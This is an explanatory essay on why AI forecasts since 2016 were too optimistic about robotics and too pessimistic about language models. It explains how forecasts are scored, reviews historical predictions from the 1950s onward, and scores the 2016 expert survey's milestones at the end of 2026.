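# Why forecasts overestimated robotics while underestimating language capabilities

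## What exactly is being compared, and how is a forecast scored?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have been predicting for decades when machines will match people at particular kinds of work, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check the forecasts. The pattern since about 2016 is that robots came later than the experts expected, while programs that work with language, including the languages of mathematics and computer code, came sooner.

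The tendency to overestimate robotics and underestimate language may be an instance of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as logic, are often easier for computers than perception and movement. It may also be partly an illusion, if people have judged robots more strictly than text. To tell, we need to know what each kind of machine must do and what counts as a wrong forecast.

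### Two kinds of machine

A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that developers train to predict text. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the run, and repeats until the reply is complete. After this initial training, developers train the model further to answer questions, reason through problems, write code and operate other software. Its input and output are both data, and a hard question doesn't change if the model spends an extra minute on it.

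The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or its surroundings and produce physical effects on the world. A robot needs motors, sensors, a power source and a control system that turns sensor readings into movements. Its computing also has to happen in real time, meaning before a deadline set by the physical situation. For example, a robot arm in a workplace must stop almost at once when a person comes near. A robot picking up a wet glass has to find it with a camera, grip it firmly enough to hold it but gently enough not to break it, detect by touch when it starts to slip, and tighten its grip within a fraction of a second, before the glass falls.

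The claim that robots are late applies only to autonomous robots, which perceive, decide and act for themselves in places that vary. Factories have long used simpler robots, such as arms that weld the same joint thousands of times a day. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of the field for the research group Epoch AI, sets aside the large majority of installed industrial robots because they follow a script or a person steers them.

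Even among these, progress depends heavily on whether the job is navigation or manipulation. Navigation means moving through a space, as a delivery robot or a driverless car does. Manipulation means handling objects with hands or grippers. Rivière and Denain found navigation in commercial use in many settings and most manipulation still in the laboratory. They attribute the difference to navigation's tolerance for small errors. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but an error that size would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Navigation also doesn't require managing contact forces, and what a robot learns in simulation transfers more reliably to the real world.

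Athletic feats can be a misleading measure of progress in robotics. In 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has (Understanding AI, 2026). But a robot that is running or dancing only has to control its own body on ground that doesn't move. Most paid physical work consists of handling objects that respond differently when gripped, such as a pillow, a bag of crisps or a glass of water.

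### Median forecasts and signed errors

Forecasters usually work with milestones, which are concrete tasks that an outsider can check. The best-known set is the 32 milestones in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a 2016 survey that 352 machine-learning researchers answered. One milestone was to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. Another was to write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors.

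The median forecast is the date by which the middle respondent gives the milestone an even chance. If five people in 2020 were asked when a robot would be as likely as not to be able to clear a dinner table, and they answered 2024, 2025, 2027, 2031 and 2050, the median would be 2027. The mean would be about 2031, because the 2050 answer alone makes it several years later. Surveys tend to use the median for this reason.

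The signed error is the actual date minus the forecast date. If a robot first clears the table in 2030, the signed error is +3 years, meaning the milestone came late and the panel overestimated progress. If the same panel's median for a program that can summarise a legal contract was 2032, and the program arrives in 2025, the error is −7 years and the panel underestimated progress. For this subject, the sign of each task's error matters more than any average, because the average here is −2 years, which looks like mild pessimism about machines in general and hides that the panel was wrong in opposite directions.

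Real surveys are messier than the invented one, and the way the answers are summarized can change whether a program counts as early or late. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. For the essay task, this gave 9.6 years, or early 2026. Patrick Levermore (2023), who later scored the same survey, took the median of the answers to one version of the question and got 7 years, or mid-2023. An essay-writing program that arrived at the start of 2025 would be about a year early by the first estimate and a year and a half late by the second.

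The phrasing of the question also affects the forecast. When asked how many years it would take for a machine to have an even chance of composing a top-forty song, respondents gave a median of ten years. When asked instead for the chance that it would happen within ten years, they gave a median of 27.5%, although the first answer implies 50%.

The date of scoring can bias the comparison of robots with language, because a milestone has a signed error only once it has happened. If its forecast date has passed and it hasn't happened, the lateness so far is a minimum. If the date is still ahead, the milestone can turn out early or stay open, but it cannot yet be late. In 2016, experts gave laundry 5.6 years and the assembly of any Lego set 8.4. They gave 33.8 years to matching the best human entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and 43.4 to routinely proving theorems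 fit for top journals. By 2026, the laundry forecast could have proved too optimistic, but the mathematics forecasts could not. A tally made after ten years therefore leans towards finding robots late and mathematics early because of the forecast dates alone. An early arrival is still a genuine error, though, since a distant forecast date does not make a milestone happen decades early.

### The Brier score

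Signed errors measure dates. Many forecasts are probabilities instead ("a 60% chance by 2028"), and for these the usual measure is the Brier score. Count an event as 1 if it happened by the stated date and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the forecast probability, square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose the invented panel had put the chance of a table-clearing robot by the end of 2028 at 60%, and the chance of a contract-summarising program by then at 30%. If the robot misses the deadline and the program meets it, the forecasts score (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.425. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. This is a poor result, because answering 50% both times would have scored 0.25 and, as Levermore notes, picking probabilities at random would score about 0.33.

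Squaring the errors removes any incentive for forecasters to misstate their beliefs. Glenn Brier, writing for the United States Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), worried that forecasters would game the scoring system instead of reporting what they believed about the weather. If the true chance of rain is p and the forecaster states f, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when f equals p. When the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21, and a forecast of 100% receives 0.30.

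Brier also compared forecasts with a simple baseline, without which a Brier score is hard to interpret. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The forecasts scored 0.19, better than the 0.42 for stating a 30% chance of rain every time. (He added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are double those of the version commonly used now.)

The Brier score also doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low, because it squares the error. The panel gave the robot too high a probability and the contract too low a one, and both errors worsened its score in the same way. A group of experts could earn a respectable Brier score overall while being too optimistic about every robot and too pessimistic about every text program.

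### Feasible, reliable, deployed

This arithmetic works only if people agree on whether the event has happened, and with machines they often disagree. It helps to separate three stages. A task is feasible when a well-funded laboratory could get a machine to do it. It is reliable when the machine does it nearly every time. It is deployed when the machine does it in ordinary paid use.

Imagine a forecast that gives a robot an even chance of emptying a household dishwasher ten years from now.

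| Stage | What happens | Year | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | A laboratory robot empties a dishwasher, slowly, with its builders standing by | 9 | −1 |
| Reliable | The robot finishes 999 loads out of 1,000 in kitchens new to it | 15 | +5 |
| Deployed | Ordinary households pay for the robot and use it | 22 | +12 |

The forecast was accurate, five years too optimistic, or twelve years too optimistic, depending on which stage is used to score it. Unless the forecaster named the stage in advance, supporters and critics can each choose the one that suits them.

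The gap between the first two rows seems to be more than a matter of polish. If the dishwasher holds thirty items and the robot handles each one correctly 99% of the time, it gets through a whole load without a mistake only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). To complete 999 loads in 1,000 without a mistake, it can make only about one mistake per 30,000 items. Understanding AI describes a real case of the same gap. The start-up Physical Intelligence rightly impressed roboticists by demonstrating ten household tasks from a public challenge, including peeling an orange. The robot succeeded 52% of the time, and on almost all of the tasks it took four to ten times as long as a person.

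Estimates of how long the gap lasts rest more on experience than on measurement. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks, a roboticist and company founder, estimates that it takes ten or more years of steady improvement to get from a laboratory demonstration to a cheap product that works 99.9% of the time, and another decade for each additional nine of reliability. He bases this on almost five decades in the field and gives no dataset. His reason is that graduate students help the robot through a laboratory demonstration, while customers have to use it at home without that help.

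Surveys have asked about different stages. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in under a year if it chose to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is a stricter test because a lab may be able to do something but never do it. Feasibility is also hard to judge from outside, so Levermore instead checked whether anyone had publicly done the task within a year after the forecast date. He accepted that this would probably miss some successes.

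### Marking essays and marking robots

Once a program has written a good essay, most people will accept that programs can write essays. When a robot has folded one shirt, they ask how many takes the video needed, whether a person was controlling the robot, whether it could fold a different shirt in a different room, and whether anybody would pay for that. These questions are fair, but if people ask them only about robots, robotics will look late and language will look early even where the two have advanced equally far.

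The double standard has some justification. A companion piece, *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most successful AI products have a person in the loop whose intelligence makes up for their errors. A search engine offers ten results and the user discards nine. Someone who gets a bad draft of an essay can easily ask for another, so a one-in-five failure rate is tolerable in a program that writes essays but not in a robot that handles glasses. Some of the gap in scoring therefore reflects a real difference in what the work demands, and correcting for the whole gap would hide that difference.

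The 2016 survey set both strict and lenient milestones for language and for robots. The essay milestone required only a single essay, while the laundry milestone set a standard for both quality and speed. But a theorem-proving machine had to work "routinely and autonomously", and a telephone banking system had to annoy customers no more than human staff do, while the milestone for a running robot was a single race. Judgments about whether milestones had been met did not always favor language, either. In February 2023, Levermore still marked the essay as not achieved, in a set of judgments he called somewhat subjective.

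Language has been less early than the essays suggest if it is judged by the robots' standard, which is unsupervised service. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, applied something close to this standard to agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks through software. They measured whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether it still works when instructions are reworded or tools fail, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across 15 models released over about two years, accuracy rose a good deal and reliability only a little. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that popular tests of digital office work use well-defined, self-contained tasks, so even a high score would not mean a machine can do the whole job.

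The opposite correction is to judge robots by the lenient standard, but the laundry forecast was still too early by that standard. According to Rivière and Denain, the company DYNA Robotics had by February 2026 achieved a narrow kind of deployment, folding more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% of them passing for quality. With mixed clothing, Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, but its robot took about five times as long as a person even to fold a towel. The 2016 survey's median forecast for laundry was around the start of 2022. Four years later, no robot had publicly matched a shop employee across ordinary clothes. The survey asked only what a leading laboratory could do, so a demand for years of dependable service does not explain the miss. Much of the miss comes from the requirement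 that a robot fold "as fast as" the employee.

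## What was expected of robots and of language machines before 2016?

In the 1950s and 1960s, forecasters expected talking machines and working robots within about ten or twenty years, and both came decades late. Forecasts that were too optimistic about robots but too pessimistic about language machines appear only from the late 1990s onwards. The clearest example is a ranking of jobs that two Oxford researchers published in 2013.

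### Translation, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist in charge, said electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important fields in five years, perhaps three.

American government agencies then paid for about a decade of research, and in 1964 a committee under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories began to review the results. The committee, ALPAC, concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". When the Georgetown group tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed people to correct the translation. The corrected version took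 slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human translation. Readers of uncorrected machine output in physics were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

ALPAC printed samples of four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system listed a word's possible meanings and left the choice to the reader, so it described short orbital flights as "safe/not dangerous/secure". Another translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, roughly "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets". The sentences from 1954, such as "TNT is prepared from coal", were easier to read than these samples because they were simple or specially selected, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

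Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the committee that fully automatic translation would come one day, but that nobody could say when. He had written that the field had hit a "semantic barrier". A machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately, and nobody knew how to build such a machine. Free websites began offering rough translations in the late 1990s. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and by then the unedited output was usually readable in the major languages. Dostert's forecast was therefore almost forty years too early if rough translations count, and almost sixty if the unedited output has to be readable.

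### Herbert Simon's dates and Herbert Simon's order

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the best-known forecasts of the period in a talk Simon gave in 1957. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the forecasts.

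None of these tasks needs a body. The chess forecast was thirty years too early, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When the theorem forecast came true depends on how much of the work the machine must do. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since the 1930s, but machines did not both find and prove important results until the 2020s. Whether the music forecast came true is a matter of taste, and psychology never took the predicted form.

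In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That description is defensible if we count only whether the predicted events happened, but not if we measure signed error, because he had said they would happen within ten years.

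Simon also famously wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the sentence to 1965, when it appeared in a book of his essays, but Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960 and quotes the passage around it. Simon was applying comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it, even if someone else is better at everything. He thought machines would soon be able to do any job, but that people would keep their greatest relative advantage in jobs that involve flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem-solving that nobody can program, and in face-to-face service. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes another passage of the same essay, in which Simon lists what people still do best: solving problems of all kinds,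 using their senses and hands flexibly, and walking over rough ground to wherever they are needed.

Simon got the date badly wrong, but he was much better at predicting which work would stay human. Langlois judged in 2002 that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well. Simon's prediction that people would keep work that relies on hands and legs still holds up, but his prediction that they would keep work that uses the brain as an all-purpose problem-solver looks much less safe now than it did in 2002.

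### What the panels of the 1960s expected

Most of these forecasts came from one or two enthusiasts. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to get more dependable forecasts from a group. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. The aim is to let them learn from each other without the loudest or most eminent person swaying the others. Eighty-two people took part, in six panels, over four rounds about two months apart.

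The automation panel's median forecast for machine translation with correct grammar fell between 1974 and 1979. Its median for widespread "robot services", such as refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection, fell between 1979 and 1990. It expected cars with autopilots on automated highways later than that. The panel gave 1990 for a machine that could read a standard intelligence test in English and score above 150. It was too optimistic about all of these, but it expected grammatical translation first, household robots next, and high intelligence test scores at about the same time as the robots or a little later.

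The intelligence-test question also shows a weakness of the method, because the experts came to agree more closely on a less accurate answer. Between the last two rounds, the median moved from 1995 to 1990, and the range containing the middle half of the answers shrank from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000. Language models became good at such tests in the 2020s, which only the earlier, wider range reached.

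They also assumed that machines would take low-status jobs first. Gordon and Helmer expected robots to take over many services, especially menial ones, until an automated economy needed only the most capable people to manage it. The panel considered laws to protect household and service jobs from automation, but rated such laws undesirable and nearly useless.

RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), counts automatic translators among the predictions that came true, but they arrived some forty years after the panel's date. Leaving out the dates makes almost any technology forecast look more accurate.

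Others in the period expected much the same of robots. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* reported predictions that household robots in 2000 would wash the dishes, vacuum the rugs, clean the windows and cut the grass. Factories seemed an easier case, since engineers can arrange them to suit a machine. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) reproduces a forecast made by a panel of production engineers in the 1970s. The panel's median date for automating and optimising complete manufacturing plants was 1985, but plants that run without people are still the exception.

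The table scores these forecasts at the end of 2026, with a minimum error for anything that has not happened yet.

| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in important fields (Dostert, 1954) | 1957–59 | About 2016 | About +57 to +59 |
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1997 | +30 |
| Important theorem found and proved by machine (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 2020s | More than +50 |
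| Any work a person can do (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | Not yet | At least +46 |
| Translator with correct grammar (Gordon and Helmer) | 1974–79 | About 2016 | About +37 to +42 |
| Widespread robot services, including housework (Gordon and Helmer) | 1979–90 | Not yet | At least +36 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on intelligence tests (Gordon and Helmer) | 1990 | 2020s | At least +30 |
| Fully automated factories (Baudin) | 1985 | Not in general use | At least +41 |

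All of these forecasts were too optimistic. So far, the forecasters of this period have been about as wrong about language and reasoning as about robots, so the asymmetry since 2016 cannot be a fixed habit of forecasters. The robot errors may well end up larger, because they are still growing. But comparing these forecasts with reality in 1990 would have given no sign that language was the easier problem, because machines could not yet do what was predicted in either field.

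Famous forecasts are a biased sample, however, because people tend to repeat the ones that look foolish. Muehlhauser found that later writers often exaggerate the hype of the period. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations. Some forecasts were sober. In 1964 the novelist Isaac Asimov wrote that "Robots will neither be common nor very good in 2014", a passage reprinted in The Dish's *No Flying Cars Yet* (2014). He imagined a large, slow, clumsy robot housemaid as an exhibit at a world's fair that year, which fairly describes what a good laboratory could have shown. Asimov had also been impressed by a computer translating Russian on IBM's stand in 1964, two years before Pierce's committee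 reported.

Forecasters of the 1960s seem to have expected too much of technology in general, not only of AI. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought likely by 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, about 45 of the innovations came true.

### Caution, and then robots again

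Researchers became more cautious in the early 1970s. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty, and 42% said more than fifty, which meant after 2022. The first group was certainly wrong, and the last came closest, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. By 1978 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, was saying that domestic robots were between five and 500 years away, a range too wide to score.

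Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility within the next few decades, partly because earlier promises had embarrassed them. This caution may have lasted long enough to make later experts too pessimistic about language. But caution alone doesn't explain why forecasts were too low for language and too high for robotics, because robots had embarrassed the field as well. Shakey, Stanford's well-known mobile robot of around 1970, could barely get down a straight corridor.

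Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist whose explanation of why movement is hard became known as Moravec's paradox, published the most detailed robot timetable. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. Ten years later, in *Robot*, he predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, each named after an animal with comparable mental power. The lizard generation would do simple jobs in ordinary surroundings by about 2010, the mouse generation would learn from experience by 2020, the monkey generation would model the world around it by 2030, and the human generation would reason and converse by 2040.

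Moravec got these dates by estimating how much computing the brain does and extending the trend in computer prices. He put the brain at about 100 trillion instructions per second and expected a computer of that speed to cost $1,000, in 1997 dollars, by the 2020s. In 2022 a graphics card that could do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second went on sale for $1,600, or a little under $900 in 1997 money. The two units are not quite the same, but this is very close for a forecast made twenty-four years ahead. His timetable for the robots was less accurate. It was too optimistic about the earliest physical stage, since no general-purpose household robot of the lizard generation was on sale in 2010, and too pessimistic about the last mental stage, since machines were conversing and reasoning well before 2040.

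This mistake is natural if one assumes that intelligence has to be built in the order in which it evolved. The British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned similarly in a 1962 article that Muehlhauser quotes. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would be mostly a matter of money, and "the baby Newton" would cost only a little more. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. Language models have since reached university mathematics without first going through a lizard-like stage.

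The inventor Ray Kurzweil also got the order wrong, expecting capable household robots before conversational computers. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that robots for cleaning and other chores would be common and reliable by 2019. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, by holding a typed conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human one, by 2029. The robots are at least seven years late, but a language model has passed an easier form of the test ahead of his date. In an experiment published in 2025, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model picked the model as the human more often than not. Kurzweil's nearer forecasts about language were too optimistic, as the older ones had been. He expected that by 2009 people would dictate most of their text and use telephones that translated as they spoke.

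Bill Gates was more careful. In "A Robot in Every Home", an article for *Scientific American* in January 2007, he compared robotics to the personal computer business of the 1970s and foresaw robots becoming an almost universal part of daily life, but he gave no date. The article also reported that the South Korean government hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013. Thirteen years after that deadline, the country still hasn't met the target. Most of the home robots sold were vacuum cleaners, which move around a room but hardly handle anything.

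### RoboCup's long bet

One robot forecast from the 1990s is still unresolved. In 1997, researchers started RoboCup, a yearly football tournament for robots. Their goal is for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the reigning human world champions under the official rules by 2050. It is an unusually good milestone because the date is fixed, everyone knows the rules and a referee decides the result.

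In 2026, 55 humanoid teams competed at RoboCup, and two teams of eleven robots played a demonstration game. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that progress had sped up over the previous couple of years. Newer robots fall less often, and people no longer have to follow them around the pitch. Biswas credits better hardware and walking controllers that learn in simulation before they are used on a real robot. From 2028, all RoboCup football will be for humanoids.

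The tournament's trustees play the robots every year, which roughly shows how far the robots still have to go. Beating them used to be trivial. In 2026 Biswas called it less easy than before, but would not call it hard. So after 29 of the 53 years, the robots can give a team of academics some trouble. The goal could still be met, since progress need not be steady, and computer chess went from feeble to unbeatable in a few decades. Football is also easier for robots than housework, because players other than the goalkeeper rarely use their hands.

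### The economists and the jobs they thought were safe

While roboticists argued about dates, economists asked which jobs computers would take. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave the standard answer in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They argued that computers replace people at routine tasks, meaning those that a programmer can write down as explicit rules. Bookkeeping is routine in this sense, but driving a truck and writing a legal argument are not, because people who do them well cannot state the rules they follow.

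The idea behind this comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why so much work had resisted automation. It accounted well for how employment had changed since about 1980. Clerical and repetitive production jobs, mostly in the middle of the pay scale, had declined, while better-paid professional jobs and lower-paid service jobs had grown.

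Levy and Murnane applied the same reasoning to driving in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). A driver turning left across oncoming traffic must weigh so many factors at once that they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for doing it. Six years later, Google revealed that it had been testing self-driving cars on public roads, but the promises that followed far exceeded the service that was available.

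They had assumed that somebody must write the rules. A neural network learns from examples instead, so its builders need not know how the task is done, and this is how machine translation eventually became good. But Polanyi's paradox applies equally to writing a persuasive letter and gripping a wet glass. Both take tacit skill, and Autor expected both to be hard to automate. The paradox can explain why programmers failed at both for so long, but not why learning machines mastered writing long before manual skills.

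The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker had gone further than the economists in *The Language Instinct* (1994), predicting that machines would threaten stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were secure for decades. He summed up 35 years of AI research by saying that the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard. His prediction held up well for cooks and gardeners but less well for receptionists, since much of their work is conversation, which language models turned out to handle fairly well.

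The ranking that drew the most attention came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They named three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgments from nine ratings in an American government database, which describe how much dexterity, originality, persuasion and so on each job demands. When they applied the model to 702 occupations, the jobs it rated more than 70% likely to be automatable accounted for 47% of American employment.

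Newspapers often reported this as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had estimated what would be technically possible, "perhaps" within a decade or two, and did not try to predict how many jobs would actually go. They were forecasting feasibility rather than deployment, the distinction drawn above for dishwashing robots. American unemployment was below 4% ten years later, which refutes the newspapers' version but doesn't show whether the original estimate was right.

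The order of the occupations is more revealing than the total. The model gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of being automatable, landscaping workers 95% and roofers 90%. It gave mathematicians and writers about 4 or 5%, and developers of application software 4%. In 2026 no robot can roof an ordinary house or cook everything on a restaurant's menu, whereas machines routinely write code, prose and proofs. Three years before the survey of machine-learning researchers, these estimates both overestimated robotics and underestimated language capabilities, even though the paper had listed manipulation as a bottleneck.

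Part of the error probably comes from the ratings, which describe how much dexterity a job demands compared with other human jobs. A roofer needs less than a surgeon, but that barely helps predict whether a robot could do roofing, because nearly every human hand is far better than a mechanical one. Originality has the opposite problem. Few people can write a publishable essay, so the scale rates the task as very demanding, even though a machine trained on an enormous amount of text may do it without much difficulty.

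Ten years later, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, ranked occupations by their exposure to language models and got nearly the reverse order. It counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. On the broadest measure, human raters judged every task of writers and mathematicians to be exposed. Dishwashers and short-order cooks were among the occupations with no exposed tasks. The two rankings aren't fully comparable, because halving the time a task takes is a much lower bar than automating a whole job, and a measure of exposure to language models leaves out robots. But the results do show that creative intelligence, one of Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks to automation, had become less of an obstacle.

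Employment figures respond more slowly, and they reflect interest rates, hiring fashions and other factors as well as technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that from late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, while older people in the same occupations kept their jobs. The decline was among the clearest for software developers, whom Frey and Osborne had placed among the safest workers in the economy.

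## How accurate were the surveys and tournaments held since 2016?

The machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey were about right on how much progress AI would make by 2023, but wrong about which abilities would improve fastest. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022, and no robot had publicly done so by early 2026. They expected machines to match the best student mathematicians around 2050, and that happened in 2025. The main forecasting contests of the 2020s dealt with software and barely covered robots, so they don't test whether forecasters overestimated robotics. Their participants mostly underestimated language models, at least until 2025.

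### Who answered in 2016

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% of them responded. The invitation didn't mention the topic, so people with strong views about the future of AI had no special reason to take part. The organisers compared respondents with 399 people who hadn't responded and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country. But neither conference is mainly about robotics, so probably few of the people who predicted when robots would manage the physical tasks had ever built a robot.

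To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers asked each person about four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so each forecast rests on only 24 to 52 answers. Thirty people gave dates for laundry, 28 for a running race for robots, and 45 for the Putnam contest. The survey asked when a leading lab could do each task, not when one would. This matters for the computer games on the list, which may have been feasible for years before anyone built a system to play them.

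The organisers also split the respondents into two groups. One group named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other gave the chance of it being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The paper's averaged curves combine both groups' answers, and the date they give can be called the fitted median. AI Impacts, the project that ran the survey, also published each group's plain medians in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Levermore used the plain medians of the group that named years, which differ from the fitted medians by up to about nine years on a single task.

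### The score in February 2023

In February 2023, Levermore scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years after the survey, leaving out the most recent year to give labs time to turn a feasible task into a public result. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, against about nine that the experts had expected. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have worsened to about 0.27 if every forecast date had been 1.5 times further away, and to 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times nearer, so the experts had the overall pace nearly right.

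Levermore also shuffled the forecast dates at random among the tasks to test whether the experts knew which tasks would come first. The score rose to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they could tell which areas would move fastest.

Those two numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because he shuffled only once. His method rounds each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%, which puts 24 of the tasks in his table at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. If the ten successes fall at random among those forecasts, the average score is about 0.27, so his single shuffle was unlucky. A forecaster who expected nine successes but had no idea which, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored about 0.22. The experts had some idea of the order, but they scored barely better than that forecaster.

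The experts' mistakes fell into two groups. Machines could already do six tasks that the experts had given only about a 10% chance: transcribing noisy speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, explaining their moves in a game, and rebuilding a filmed scene from a new angle. Five of these six involve language or code. Machines still could not do four tasks that the experts had given about even odds: folding laundry, beating the best players at StarCraft, beating the best players at Angry Birds, and learning Atari games in twenty minutes. Levermore drew the same contrast between text and coding, which progressed faster than forecast, and games and robotics, which progressed more slowly.

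With so few tasks, a single verdict can noticeably change the Brier score. An earlier version of Levermore's post gave a score of 0.19, and changing the verdict on one of the 10% tasks would be enough to produce the difference between the two versions.

Scott Alexander graded the same survey a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. He counted six milestones that the experts had expected too early and six too late, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". Neither his total nor Levermore's shows the asymmetry between robotics and language.

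### Eleven milestones at the end of 2026

Nearly four more years have passed, and several of the distant dates have turned out badly wrong. The table gives the forecasts in years after mid-2016, with most errors rounded to the nearest year. A positive error means the task came later than forecast.

| Milestone | Fitted median | Plain median | First met | Signed error (fitted) | Signed error (plain) |
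|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | 5.5 | Not by early 2026 | At least +4 | At least +4 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 8.4 | 10 | No public success known | +2 or more if still unmet | +0.5 or more if still unmet |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km on two legs | 11.8 | 10 | April 2026 | −2 | 0 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | 10 | 2021 | −3 | −5 |
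| Write a school history essay that gets high grades | 9.6 | 7 | 2023 | −3 | 0 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US top 40 | 11.4 | 10 | Disputed | None yet | None yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | 33.8 | 35 | Late 2025 | −24 | −26 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | 50 | 2026, on a lenient reading | −33 | −40 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 33 | 30 | Open | Not due until 2049 | Not due until 2046 |
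| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from the screen image | 6 | 5 | Not by 2023 | At least +1 | At least +2 |
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 3 | 4 | Not by 2023 | At least +4 | At least +3 |

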